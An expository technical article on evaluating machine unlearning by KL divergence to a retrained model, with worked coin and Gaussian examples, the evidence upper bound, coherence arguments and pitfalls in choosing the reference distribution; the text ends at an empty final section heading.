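# Measuring machine unlearning by KL divergence to the retrained model: the reference, the direction and the baseline

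## What is compared when an unlearned model is scored against a retrained one?

Machine unlearning is the removal of the influence of some training data from a trained model, so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on those data. To measure how close a method comes to this goal, researchers often train a second model without the unwanted data and compute the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

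Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, Canada's PIPEDA and the California Consumer Privacy Act, under which people can ask a company to delete their data. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) points out that deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it. *Learning with Unlearning* (Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang, 2026) describes a harder case, in which a robotic system learns from one surgeon after another, and months later the operator has to remove one patient's influence from parameters that several subsequent tasks have reused. Operators may also find that training data are wrong, out of date or planted by an attacker, and want the model that clean data would have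 given.

The forget set is the training examples whose influence has to be removed, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. Some papers call these the erased and remaining data. A forget set can be one person's records, a whole class of images or a random sample. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, for instance, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on 40,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and chose 5,000 of them at random as the forget set.

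### Retraining as the standard

The obvious way to unlearn is to discard the model and train a new one on the retain set alone. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, call this the "most legitimate" way. The forget set never enters the new training run, so it can leave no trace there. But according to Mercuri and colleagues (2022), training a modern deep model can take up to several weeks and cost millions of dollars, and an operator might have to retrain for every batch of deletion requests. Retraining therefore serves as the standard, and researchers look for a cheaper method that meets it. With small research models, it is practical to run both retraining and the unlearning method. Retraining took Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues under five minutes, and their unlearning method took about three.

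Exact unlearning is any procedure that yields the same distribution of models as retraining. Definitions differ on what has to match. Mercuri and colleagues require the same distribution of outputs at every input, while Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, require the same distribution of weights, which is stronger. Some exact schemes avoid full retraining. SISA, for example, splits the training data into separate parts, trains a sub-model on each, and averages their predictions. When a deletion request arrives, the operator retrains only the sub-model whose part contained the example. The saving disappears if the forget set is spread over every part.

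Approximate unlearning covers everything else, typically methods that adjust the existing weights and stop near the retrained result. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) applied a statistical test for identical distributions to several such methods, and every one differed detectably from retraining. The useful thing to know about an approximate method is therefore how large the difference is.

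The retrained model can be expected to classify much of the forget set correctly. It has not seen a forgotten picture of a ship, for example, but it has learned about ships from thousands of others. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, removed a hundred images of one CIFAR-10 class and retrained. The new network misclassified 19.3% of those images, while the original had misclassified none. In the experiment of Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues, the retrained model classified 86.32% of the forget set correctly, almost the same as its 85.91% on test images. An unlearning method that drives the error on the forget set to 100% has therefore gone too far. Golatkar and colleagues warn that this can make the deleted examples more noticeable to an attacker than they were before.

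### Why the comparison is between distributions

Training a neural network twice on the same data normally produces two different networks, because the starting weights and the order of the training examples are random. A number called the seed determines both. Triantafillou and colleagues, who ran a 2023 unlearning competition, therefore define success as closeness between the distribution of weights that unlearning produces over many seeds and the distribution that retraining produces over many seeds. If one compared a single unlearned network with a single retrained one, part of the difference would be due to the forget set and part to the seeds, and one couldn't separate the two.

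The training seed can affect the score considerably. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained image classifiers from 75 different seeds and ran unlearning ten times on each. For one method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, the variance of accuracy on the forgotten class across training seeds averaged 455, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. Their corrected version of this method is deterministic, so repeating it on the same trained model would not have revealed this variation. The retrained models typically varied much less, which helps when only a few can be trained.

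A Bayesian model has a distribution from the start, because it assigns a probability to each possible value of its parameters instead of settling on one. It then updates these probabilities using data. Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of fair coins and biased coins that land heads nine times in ten, and someone draws one coin. The prior, which is the probability of each type before any flip, is 0.5. The coin is then flipped twice and lands heads both times. The likelihood, which is the probability of those data under each hypothesis, is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.81 for a biased one. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the results add up to one gives the posterior, which is 0.24 for fair and 0.76 for biased. If a deletion request covers one of the two flips, starting again from the prior with the remaining flip gives 0.36 for fair and 0.64 for biased. Unlearning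 should recover these probabilities, which do not depend on a random seed. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Unlearning*, treat larger models in the same way, with the parameters of, say, a logistic regression in place of the type of coin.

The word "posterior" is confusing in this literature because it, or its notation, refers to three different things. The first is the Bayesian posterior just described, a distribution over parameters given data, which Nguyen and colleagues write p(θ|D). The second is the distribution of trained weights over random seeds. Golatkar and colleagues write it P(w|D), which looks the same, but it involves neither a prior nor a likelihood. If training were deterministic, this distribution would put all its probability on one point, even if the data left the right weights very uncertain. The third is the list of probabilities that a classifier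 gives for a single input, which for a CIFAR-10 image is ten numbers that add up to one. Chen and colleagues call these numbers "posteriors". A single trained network gives them quickly, whereas estimating the distribution over seeds takes many training runs, and the Bayesian posterior usually has to be approximated. A divergence measured on one of these objects is not comparable with a divergence measured on another.

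Whichever object is meant, an evaluation involves three versions of it: the original distribution O, after training on all the data; the unlearned distribution U; and the retrained distribution R, after training on the retain set only. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues show all three on a single photograph of a bird from their forget set. The original model classified it as a bird with probability 0.999. The retrained and unlearned models both classified it as a cat, with probabilities 0.777 and 0.901. Unlearning moved the prediction to the retrained model's answer, which is the target even though it is wrong, but with too much confidence. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* builds a second test on the same three distributions, which counts unlearning as effective if U is close to R relative to U's distance from O.

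### The Kullback-Leibler divergence

For two distributions P and Q over the same set of outcomes, the divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

Here x runs over the possible outcomes, and P(x) and Q(x) are their probabilities under the two distributions. The logarithm is positive where P gives an outcome more probability than Q does, and negative where it gives less. Weighting each logarithm by P(x) makes the sum an average over outcomes drawn from P, the distribution named first. For continuous quantities such as weights, an integral replaces the sum. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

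Suppose you observe one outcome and want to know whether it came from P or Q. The log ratio measures how strongly that outcome favours P, and the divergence is the average strength of this evidence when outcomes come from P. A large KL(U‖R) therefore means that samples from the unlearned model are, on average, easy to recognise as not coming from the retrained model.

Take the coins again, with F for the fair one and B for the biased one:

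KL(F‖B) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats

KL(B‖F) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

Individual terms can be negative, as these are, but the total never is, and it equals zero if and only if the two distributions are identical. The divergence can therefore serve as a score for unlearning, with zero meaning a perfect match with retraining.

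The two results also show that the divergence is not symmetric. Most of KL(F‖B) comes from tails, which the fair coin produces half the time but the biased coin rarely produces. Tails contribute little to KL(B‖F) because it averages over flips of the biased coin. Papers on unlearning use both KL(U‖R) and KL(R‖U), which penalise different errors.

The divergence can also be infinite. If a two-headed coin, H, replaces the biased one, KL(F‖H) is infinite because the fair coin sometimes lands tails and H never does, which leads to a division by zero. KL(H‖F) is still finite, at ln 2, or 0.693 nats. In general, the divergence is infinite whenever the second distribution gives zero probability to something the first allows. This is rarely a practical problem for a classifier's predictions, because the network's final step is usually a softmax, which gives every class at least a little probability.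 But a single trained network, treated as a distribution over weights, has all its probability on one point. The divergence between two such networks is infinite if their weights differ at all, which is another reason a single network is not enough.

The same formula applies to the belief about the bag of coins and to the photograph of the bird. For the coins, KL(O‖R) between the belief after two flips and the belief after one is 0.034 nats, so the deleted flip had made little difference. For the bird, if the nine classes other than "cat" are grouped together, the unlearned model gives 0.901 and 0.099 and the retrained model gives 0.777 and 0.223, so KL(U‖R) is 0.053 nats. Grouping outcomes never increases a divergence, so the value for all ten classes is at least 0.053 nats. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues average KL(U‖R) over the 5,000 images in the forget set, and the methods they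 tested scored between 0.380 and 0.482.

### Other common measures

Accuracy on the forget set would not have shown the discrepancy on the bird, because the unlearned and retrained models make the same mistake and accuracy doesn't measure how confidently they make it.

Another popular measure is the membership inference attack, which uses a model's behaviour to guess whether a given example was in its training set. The evaluator checks whether the attack does about as well against the unlearned model as against the retrained one. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) found that the choice of attack can change which of two unlearning methods scores better. A weak attack may fail to distinguish between methods. In *SUPREME*, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) had face-recognition models forget whole identities, and every method's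 average attack score was within 0.05 of the retrained model's. But on held-out photographs of the forgotten people, accuracy differed from the retrained model's by between 0 and 89 percentage points.

The plain distance between the two models' weights, another possible measure, is a poor guide to how similarly they behave. In the same experiments, on a small network called ResNet-18, all six methods ended at nearly the same distance from the retrained weights, between 31.5 and 32.3, even though one missed the retrained model's accuracy by 89 points and two matched it exactly.

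## Why is the posterior given the remaining data the target, and how is the distance to it written?

For a Bayesian model, the original distribution O is the posterior given all the data, p(θ|all), and the retrained distribution R is the posterior given the retain set, p(θ|retain). Retraining computes R by starting from the prior and processing the retain set again. With Bayes' rule, R can also be computed from O using only the forget set. The same rule gives an expression for how far an imperfect result U is from R.

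### Dividing out the forget set

A posterior does not depend on the order in which the data arrive, so one can always treat the forget set as the last batch. Suppose also that the two sets are conditionally independent, which means that for anyone who knows θ, the retain set carries no further information about the forget set. Then O is R updated on the forget set:

p(θ|all) = p(θ|retain) p(forget|θ) / p(forget|retain).

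The denominator is the probability that the retrained model gives to the forget set, averaged over its uncertainty about θ. It is the same for every θ, so

p(θ|retain) ∝ p(θ|all) / p(forget|θ),

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling to add up to one. Learning multiplies by a likelihood, and deletion divides by it. With the bag of coins, the belief after two heads was 0.236 for fair and 0.764 for biased. Dividing by the likelihood of one head, 0.5 and 0.9, gives 0.472 and 0.849, which rescale to 0.36 and 0.64. That is the belief one reaches by starting again with a single flip.

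A continuous example has ten measurements of an unknown quantity θ, each with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The measurements average 1.0, and two of them, both equal to 3, must be deleted. The prior is flat, meaning it favours no value of θ, so the posterior is a Gaussian centred on the average of the data, with variance one over the number of points. The original posterior is therefore O = N(1.0, 1/10), where N(m, v) is a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. The ten points add up to 10 and the remaining eight to 4, so the posterior given the remaining data is R = N(0.5, 1/8), which gives a lower and less certain estimate of θ.

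Division gives the same answer. Apart from constants, the logarithm of O's density is −5(θ − 1)², and the log likelihood of the two deleted points is −(3 − θ)². Subtracting the second from the first leaves

−5(θ − 1)² + (3 − θ)² = −4(θ − 0.5)² + 5,

which is the log density of N(0.5, 1/8), again apart from a constant.

Deletion can also change the shape of the posterior. Nguyen and colleagues construct a case in which O is an equal mixture of two Gaussians, N(0, 1) and N(2, 1), and dividing by the forget set's likelihood removes the second Gaussian, leaving R = N(0, 1). They note that exact division is straightforward when the parameters take discrete values, and relatively simple when the prior is conjugate, meaning that the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions as the prior. For most other models, the rescaled ratio has no convenient form. One then chooses a manageable family,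 such as Gaussians, and looks for the member U that is closest to R.

### The evidence upper bound

Minimising KL(U‖R) seems to require R, which is what the operator wanted to avoid computing. Nguyen and colleagues remove this obstacle with a short derivation. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule and rearranging gives, at every θ,

log p(forget|retain) = log p(forget|θ) + log p(θ|retain) − log p(θ|all).

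Now add and subtract log U(θ), the log density of the candidate:

log p(forget|retain) = log p(forget|θ) + log[ U(θ)/p(θ|all) ] − log[ U(θ)/p(θ|retain) ].

Then average both sides over θ drawn from U. The left-hand side is a constant and stays as it is. The last two terms become KL divergences, because each is the average of a log ratio under the distribution in its numerator:

log p(forget|retain) = E_U[log p(forget|θ)] + KL(U‖O) − KL(U‖R).

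Moving the last term to the left gives the identity:

EUBO = E_U[log p(forget|θ)] + KL(U‖O) = log p(forget|retain) + KL(U‖R).

EUBO stands for evidence upper bound. The evidence is p(forget|retain), and the EUBO is never less than log p(forget|retain) because KL(U‖R) is never negative. Any change to U that lowers the EUBO lowers KL(U‖R) by the same amount.

The first expression for the EUBO contains the candidate, the original posterior O and the likelihood of the forget set. It does not contain R or the retain set, whose influence is already in O, so an operator who no longer has the retain set can still minimise the EUBO.

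Minimising its first term, the average log likelihood of the forget set, pushes U towards parameters that explain the deleted data badly. The second term penalises U for moving away from O, which also encodes everything learned from the retain set. Without this penalty, the first term could fall without limit while the model became useless, which Nguyen and colleagues call catastrophic unlearning. They point out that two earlier methods had to add a safeguard to their loss functions to prevent this, whereas here the penalty follows from the definition of the target.

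In the ten-point example, four candidates show the trade-off (all values in nats):

| Candidate U | E_U[log p(forget\|θ)] | KL(U‖O) | EUBO | KL(U‖R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O = N(1.0, 1/10) | −5.94 | 0 | −5.94 | 1.01 |
| R = N(0.5, 1/8) | −8.21 | 1.26 | −6.95 | 0 |
| N(0, 1/8) | −10.96 | 5.01 | −5.95 | 1.00 |
| N(−1, 1/8) | −17.96 | 20.01 | 2.05 | 9.00 |

From O to R, the first term falls by 2.28 and the penalty rises by 1.26, so their sum falls by 1.01. Beyond R, the penalty grows faster than the first term falls. The third candidate moves the estimate twice as far as it should, which leaves it about as far from R as the original model is.

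The first row also serves as a check on the identity. With U = O the penalty is zero, so the EUBO is just the average log likelihood of the two deleted points. Each has log density −½ ln(2π) − ½(3 − θ)², and under O the average of (3 − θ)² is 2² + 0.1, so the total is −1.84 − 4.10 = −5.94. For the evidence, R predicts both deleted points to be near 0.5, each with variance 1.125, and with covariance 0.125 because they share the same unknown θ. The log density of this joint Gaussian at (3, 3) is −ln(2π) − ½ ln 1.25 − 5 = −6.95. The difference between −5.94 and −6.95 is 1.01. The standard formula for two Gaussians gives the same result directly:

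KL(N(m₁, v₁)‖N(m₂, v₂)) = ½ ln(v₂/v₁) + [v₁ + (m₁ − m₂)²]/(2v₂) − ½

KL(O‖R) = 0.11 + 1.40 − 0.50 = 1.01 nats.

The EUBO can therefore rank candidates, but it does not by itself give their distance from R. A value of −5.94 means little until one knows that the minimum is −6.95. In principle, one can also calculate that minimum from O and the forget set, since 1/p(forget|retain) is the average of 1/p(forget|θ) over O. But the parameters that explain the forget set worst dominate this average, and random samples from O rarely include them, so the resulting estimate can be poor. The identity also assumes that O is exact. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning* (2022) points out that if training gave only an approximation to O, minimising the EUBO leads towards a surrogate reference that is not guaranteed to be close to R.

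Jose and Simeone (2021), in *A unified PAC-Bayesian framework for machine unlearning via information risk minimization*, use the same divergence to define ε-certified unlearning, which an algorithm satisfies if KL(U‖R) ≤ ε. In their setting the algorithm starts from one trained model, and U is the distribution of its output averaged over all the models that training might have produced. A stricter condition, which implies the averaged one, requires the bound to hold for every possible starting model.

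Jose and Simeone also interpret the EUBO as part of an upper bound on the unlearned model's average log loss on new data. The bound comes from PAC-Bayesian theory, which limits the loss on new data by a training loss plus a KL divergence from a reference distribution. Here the forget set's log likelihood replaces the training loss, and O is the reference. But the bound includes another constant whose size they do not specify, so it gives no numerical guarantee. Because it concerns performance on new data, it also does not show whether the forget set still influences the model.

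### Models trained with a loss

Many models have no likelihood or prior, only a loss that training reduces. Bermudez, Perlaza and Esnaola (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Gibbs Supervised Learning Algorithms*, prove a matching result for Gibbs algorithms. A Gibbs algorithm draws its parameters at random, with probability proportional to

Q(θ) exp(−L(θ)/λ).

Here L is the average loss on the training data, Q is a reference distribution that acts as a prior, and λ is a regularisation factor. A larger λ keeps the result closer to Q.

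To unlearn, Bermudez and colleagues find the distribution that maximises the expected loss on the forget set minus a multiple of the distribution's KL divergence from O. Let n be the number of training points, f the number to forget, and r the number that remain. If the multiple is λn/f, the solution is exactly the Gibbs algorithm trained on the retain set alone, with the new regularisation factor λn/r. As with the EUBO, the objective depends on the retain set only through O.

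The factor has to change because L is an average, so removing points gives each remaining point more weight. The larger factor cancels this gain. In the ten-point example, with half the squared error as the loss, the ordinary posterior is a Gibbs algorithm with λ = 1/10. For the remaining eight points, the rule gives λ = 1/8, which again yields the ordinary posterior. Retraining with the old value of 1/10 would give N(0.5, 1/10), and exact deletion would appear to have missed its target slightly.

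The balance between the two terms therefore can't be chosen freely. In their more general theorem, it determines the weight on the forget set. The right balance brings this weight to zero, but too much emphasis on the forget-set term makes it negative, so that the model learns to contradict the deleted data. Counting the forget-set term of the EUBO twice in the ten-point example gives N(−0.33, 1/6), which is 2.80 nats from R and much worse than doing nothing. Counting it five times leaves no valid distribution, because the density grows without limit as θ falls.

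### From parameters to predictions

Users of a model see its predictions and not its parameters. Nguyen and colleagues first considered measuring the predictive gap, the divergence between the predictions of U and those of R, but each prediction is an average over all values of θ and often has no closed form. They use the parameter gap instead, because the predictive gap can never exceed it:

KL(U‖R) for a new observation y ≤ KL(U‖R) for the parameters θ.

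This is a case of the data-processing inequality, the principle that passing two distributions through the same process cannot make them easier to tell apart. To see why it holds, imagine drawing θ from U or from R and then drawing y from p(y|θ). Consider the pair (θ, y). Its probability is U(θ)p(y|θ) in the first case and R(θ)p(y|θ) in the second. The factor p(y|θ) cancels in the ratio, so the divergence between the two distributions of pairs is just the parameter gap. One can also split that divergence by looking at y first:

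parameter gap = predictive gap + average KL between the two beliefs about θ after seeing y.

The last term averages over observations y drawn from U's predictions. KL divergence is never negative, so the predictive gap cannot be the larger of the two. The argument also holds with U and R exchanged, and Nguyen and colleagues state both versions.

In the ten-point example, the next measurement adds its own noise of variance 1 to the uncertainty about θ. The original model predicts N(1.0, 1.1) and the retrained model predicts N(0.5, 1.125). The divergence between these predictions is 0.11 nats, compared with 1.01 nats between the posteriors for θ. The other 0.90 nats is the average disagreement about θ that remains after one new measurement. Noise obscures most of the difference between the models in a single prediction, but less of it when many measurements are predicted jointly. The divergence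 rises to 0.56 nats for the next ten measurements and 0.94 nats for the next hundred.

A small parameter gap therefore guarantees a small predictive gap, but not the reverse. If different parameters give the same predictions, U and R can differ greatly over the parameters and still give identical predictions.

### Deletion without loss of information

So far R has been the target because it is what retraining would produce. Montcho, Rue and Filippone (2026), in *Coherent Information Deletion*, reach it without assuming that unlearning should imitate retraining. They build on an argument of the statistician Arnold Zellner, who measured information by logarithms of probabilities and showed that Bayes' theorem neither loses nor invents any when it combines a prior with data. Montcho and colleagues run the accounts in reverse. The input to a deletion is the information in O and in the probability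 of the full data, less the forget set's contribution. The output is the information in the candidate U and in the probability of the retain set:

Δ(U) = E_U[log U(θ) + log p(retain)] − E_U[log p(θ|all) + log p(all) − log p(forget|θ)].

Substituting Bayes' rule turns Δ(U) into KL(U‖R), which is zero when U is the retrained posterior R and positive otherwise.

The theorem requires the forget set to have positive likelihood wherever the candidate puts probability, and the ratio of posterior to likelihood to have a finite total so that it can be normalized. It does not require conditional independence. For instance, in a time series where each value depends on the previous one, the result still holds with p(forget|θ, retain) in place of p(forget|θ).

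The algebra is the same as in the EUBO identity, and how convincing the theorem is depends on whether one accepts its way of counting information. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, recall that José Bernardo questioned this when discussing Zellner's paper, because he doubted whether the information in log probabilities is compatible with the information in log likelihoods. If it is not, adding and subtracting the two has no clear meaning.

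### What coherence fixes

The second theorem of Montcho and colleagues avoids this accounting. It adapts an argument about learning by Bissiri and colleagues, who wanted to update beliefs using a loss when no likelihood is available. They required the final belief to be the same whether two pieces of data arrive together or one after the other, and showed that the penalty for moving away from the prior must then be a KL divergence.

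For deletion, let P be the current belief and ℓ the loss contributed by the data to be removed. The new belief is the distribution Q that minimises

−E_Q[ℓ(θ)] + D(Q, P),

where D is some penalty for leaving P. The first term is the usual expected loss with its sign reversed. Montcho and colleagues call a deletion rule sequentially coherent if removing ℓ₁ and then ℓ₂ gives the same belief as removing ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ at once. An operator who receives two deletion requests would want this, since the final model should not depend on whether the requests came in one batch.

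The theorem applies to g-divergences, also called f-divergences, which are penalties of the form D(Q, P) = E_P[g(Q/P)], where g is convex and differentiable and g(1) = 0. Choosing g(x) = x ln x gives KL(Q‖P), while g(x) = −ln x gives KL(P‖Q) and g(x) = (x − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. By the theorem, if the minimiser always exists, is unique and satisfies sequential coherence, then D(Q, P) = c KL(Q‖P) for some positive constant c.

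The proof needs only two parameter values, θ₁ and θ₂. If deletion changes the probability of θ₁ from p₀ to p, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

g′(p/p₀) − g′((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) = ℓ(θ₁) − ℓ(θ₂).

When one deletion follows another, the right-hand sides add, so coherence requires the left-hand sides to add too. As p₀ tends to zero with the ratios fixed, this condition reduces to h(xy) = h(x) + h(y), where h(x) = g′(x) − g′(1). The only continuous solutions are multiples of the logarithm. Integrating gives g(x) = c x ln x plus a linear term, which contributes nothing to the divergence.

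In the coin example, the probability of the fair coin is 0.236 after two heads, and deleting both heads should bring it back to 0.5. With the KL penalty it returns to 0.5 whether we delete the heads one at a time or together. With the chi-squared penalty, deleting them one at a time gives 0.349 and deleting them together gives 0.342.

Coherence does not determine the constant c. Montcho and colleagues fix it by also requiring that deleting all the data restore the prior. The minimiser is then exactly the posterior given the retained data, for both ordinary and loss-based posteriors.

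The theorem compares KL only with other g-divergences, so it does not cover other kinds of distance, such as those based on how far probability has to move. *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference* (2022) likewise describes the corresponding result for learning as showing that, among g-divergences, KL is necessary and sufficient for coherence.

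The theorem also concerns the penalty for leaving the current belief, which is KL(U‖O) for a first deletion. It does not by itself prove that KL(U‖R) is the right score for an unlearned model. With that penalty fixed, KL(U‖R) is exactly the amount by which U falls short of the best achievable objective. But an evaluator could instead use KL(R‖U) or the chi-squared divergence, which are also zero only when U equals R. The ranking of two imperfect candidates can depend on which divergence the evaluator uses.

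## Which retrained distribution serves as the reference?

In the ten-point example, R has a formula, so anyone can compute KL(U‖R) exactly. For most models, R has no formula. The evaluator has to use a substitute, and any error in it becomes an error in the score.

### Posteriors over parameters

The exact posterior on the retain set adds no error, and with a conjugate prior it takes almost no computation. It is most useful in small test cases. In the mixture example of Nguyen and colleagues, R is known to be N(0, 1), but they gave their unlearning methods only a Gaussian approximation to O, N(1.004, 1.390²), which is 0.64 nats from R. Their two methods, which each minimise the divergence in one direction, ended at N(0.060, 1.000²) and N(0.062, 1.018²), both about 0.002 nats from R. Because the reference is exact, the remaining divergence includes every source of error, even the poor starting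 approximation.

For larger models, Nguyen and colleagues use a variational approximation to R as the reference. Variational inference finds the distribution q in a manageable family that has the smallest KL(q‖R). Fitting q requires a full training run on the retain set, but q has a known density that is easy to compare with U.

The approximation tends to be too narrow. Suppose R is a Gaussian over two parameters that each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.9. If the family contains only Gaussians with independent parameters, its best member has the right means but gives each parameter a variance of 0.19. An unlearning method that recovered R perfectly would score 3.43 nats against this reference, while a method that reproduced the approximation would score zero.

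q can still be a reasonable reference, because an operator who retrained would run variational inference again and obtain q. If U comes from the same family, the two also share much of their approximation error, so the score mostly reflects the unlearning. Nguyen and colleagues use q even in a regression with four coefficients, where they know the exact posterior is Gaussian. They represent every distribution with independent Gaussians so that the example has the same kind of error as a larger model. The score then measures the distance to what the operator would have obtained, which may differ from the distance to R.

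Unlike variational inference, Markov chain Monte Carlo does not restrict its approximation to a family of distributions. It takes a long random walk through the parameters, with steps chosen so that the walk spends time in each region in proportion to the region's probability under R. A longer walk gives a more accurate approximation. But standard versions evaluate the likelihood of the whole retain set at every step, which takes a lot of computation for a large network, and a walk that is too short can miss a region of plausible parameters.

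The walk also produces samples rather than a density. An evaluator can average the samples' predictions and compare the result with U's predictions. The evaluator can also use the samples to rank candidates by KL(R‖U), since this equals a constant minus the average of log U over the samples. The constant requires a separate estimate, so the samples alone do not give the size of the parameter gap.

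### The surrogate reference

An operator who has discarded the retain set can't use any of these references. What remains is to take the approximate posterior given all the data, q(θ|all), and divide out the forget set's likelihood:

surrogate ∝ q(θ|all) / p(forget|θ).

This surrogate reference needs no retraining. Nguyen and colleagues use it as the target of their methods when they don't have the exact O, but they evaluate the results against a variational posterior obtained by retraining.

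Dividing the exact O by the forget set's likelihood always gives a valid distribution, because that likelihood is a factor of O. An approximation of O may not contain that factor. According to *Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning*, the result of the division may then fail to normalise, meaning that no rescaling makes it add up to one, or it may normalise to the wrong distribution.

Here is a case of the first failure from the same paper. A single parameter has a prior proportional to exp(−θ⁴ + 1.5θ²), and two observations have likelihoods exp(−(θ + 1)²) and exp(−(θ − 1)²). Apart from a constant, the log posterior is −θ⁴ − 0.5θ². A Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to the curvature at the posterior's peak, so it drops the fourth power and gives N(0, 1). Dividing by the second likelihood leaves a log density of

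−0.5θ² + (θ − 1)² = 0.5θ² − 2θ + 1,

which grows without limit in both directions. Yet the true posterior given the first observation is well behaved, with a peak near −0.9. The approximation had discarded the θ⁴ term, which is what keeps the tails under control.

The ten-point example can show the second failure. Suppose the operator's approximation to O has the right mean but half the variance, N(1.0, 1/20). Dividing out the two deleted measurements gives N(0.78, 1/18), whereas R is N(0.5, 1/8). This surrogate looks sound, but a method that recovered R exactly would score 0.91 nats against it, nearly as much as the 1.01 nats the original posterior scores against R.

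*Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning* also includes a test on a neural network. The researchers drew 300 points from a sine wave, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and fitted a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. They deleted the middle 200 points, which left a cluster of 50 on each side. A model retrained on the two clusters should become less certain in the gap between them. The researchers ran the test with a Laplace approximation and a variational one, both with independent Gaussians for the weights, and retrained each kind on the clusters for comparison.

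Both unlearning methods have a setting, λ, that limits how far the result moves from the original posterior. In the Laplace version, λ is the weight on staying close to that posterior. In the variational version, it is a threshold that Nguyen and colleagues introduced. The method does not divide by the likelihood where the original density is less than λ times its peak. Large values of λ kept both models close to where they started. With a smaller value, the Laplace version shifted slightly and became less certain in the gap, as it should. The variational version moved further, and in one case its predictions missed one of the two clusters it was supposed to retain. Very small values made the deleted points extremely unlikely under the resulting posteriors, which retraining would not do.

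The researchers compared the predictions by eye on one synthetic dataset, so the test shows that the surrogate can fail in a small network but not how often it does. They also warn that errors can build up over repeated deletions, since each deletion starts from the result of the last.

### One retrained network or many

For an ordinary neural network, the usual reference is a single retrained network. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026), which covers recognising people's engagement from recorded clips, uses one retrained network for each forget set. Each is trained with the same architecture, preprocessing and optimisation procedure as the original, leaving out only the clips of the people to be forgotten.

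Using a single retrained network as the reference requires one training run per forget set, but one random draw then represents the whole distribution R. Suppose two retrained networks differ only in their seeds, and on some image they assign the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. If we group the other classes together, the divergence of the first from the second is 0.23 nats, although both are equally good examples of retraining. An unlearned model that resembled the first network would score worse if the second were the reference.

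In *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) argue that comparisons with retrained models are often unreliable because of this randomness. They prefer a score based on how well a membership inference attack distinguishes forget examples from unused test examples. Averaging over all ways of dividing the data cancels any bias the attack has towards particular examples, so retraining gets a perfect score by construction. The score requires no retrained reference, but it measures what an attacker can infer rather than the distance to R.

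The alternative is to retrain many times. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) compares 100 unlearned networks with 100 retrained ones by computing the KL divergence between the distributions of their margins on each input. A margin is a number that measures how strongly a classifier favours the correct class. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2025) uses the same score with 30 retrained networks for each forget set. Retraining this many times is practical for small image classifiers, but even a second retrained copy may be impractical for a model that takes weeks to train.

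Georgiev and colleagues also predict the outputs of retrained networks without retraining for each forget set. They train networks on many random subsets of the data and use them to estimate β_i(x), the effect of training example i on the output for input x. They then subtract the sum of β_i(x) over the forget set from the current model's output. On CIFAR-10, they tried between 1,000 and 40,000 training runs to estimate these effects, but the estimates can be reused for any later forget set. In the examples they plot, the predicted margins closely match those of retrained networks.

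They use these predictions as a target for unlearning and score the result against real retrained networks. If the predictions also served as the reference, a method trained to match them would score well even where the predictions were wrong.

### Independence from the forget set

Golatkar and colleagues compare the unlearned weights with S₀(w), where w is the weights from training on the retain set and S₀ is some further processing. They require that S₀ not depend on the forget set. As a footnote explains, S₀ could otherwise ignore w and train a new network on all the data. An unlearning method that left the original network unchanged would then produce weights with exactly the same distribution as the reference, so the divergence would be zero even though the method had removed nothing.

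The threshold λ in the variational surrogate can have the same effect. At λ = 1, the method never divides by the likelihood, so the surrogate is the original posterior and leaving the model unchanged gets a perfect score.

A reference can also depend on the forget set in a less visible way. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the forget set is 10,000 of the 60,000 clothing images in the Fashion-MNIST training set. They treat only the 650 weights of the last layer as uncertain and hold about 125,000 others fixed during both unlearning and retraining. If those fixed weights came from training on all the images, as they probably did, the retrained reference still uses features learned partly from the forget set. The score can then detect a failure to unlearn in the last layer but not in the layers below it.

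Pretraining raises a similar problem, because the retrained model may have already learned from the data it is supposed to lack. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025), models trained to classify ImageNet-1K have to forget some of its classes. The researchers trained one architecture from scratch, but started two others from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which contains most of ImageNet-1K. Unless the forgotten classes were removed before pretraining, the "retrained" versions of those two had already been trained on them.

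*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses the original model in place of the retrained one, and acknowledges that the original still carries the forget set's influence. The method queries the original model only on held-out inputs and averages over them to try to weaken this influence. That may be good enough for a training target, but an evaluation reference built this way could give a method a better score for keeping what it should have removed.

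### Other training algorithms and ensembles

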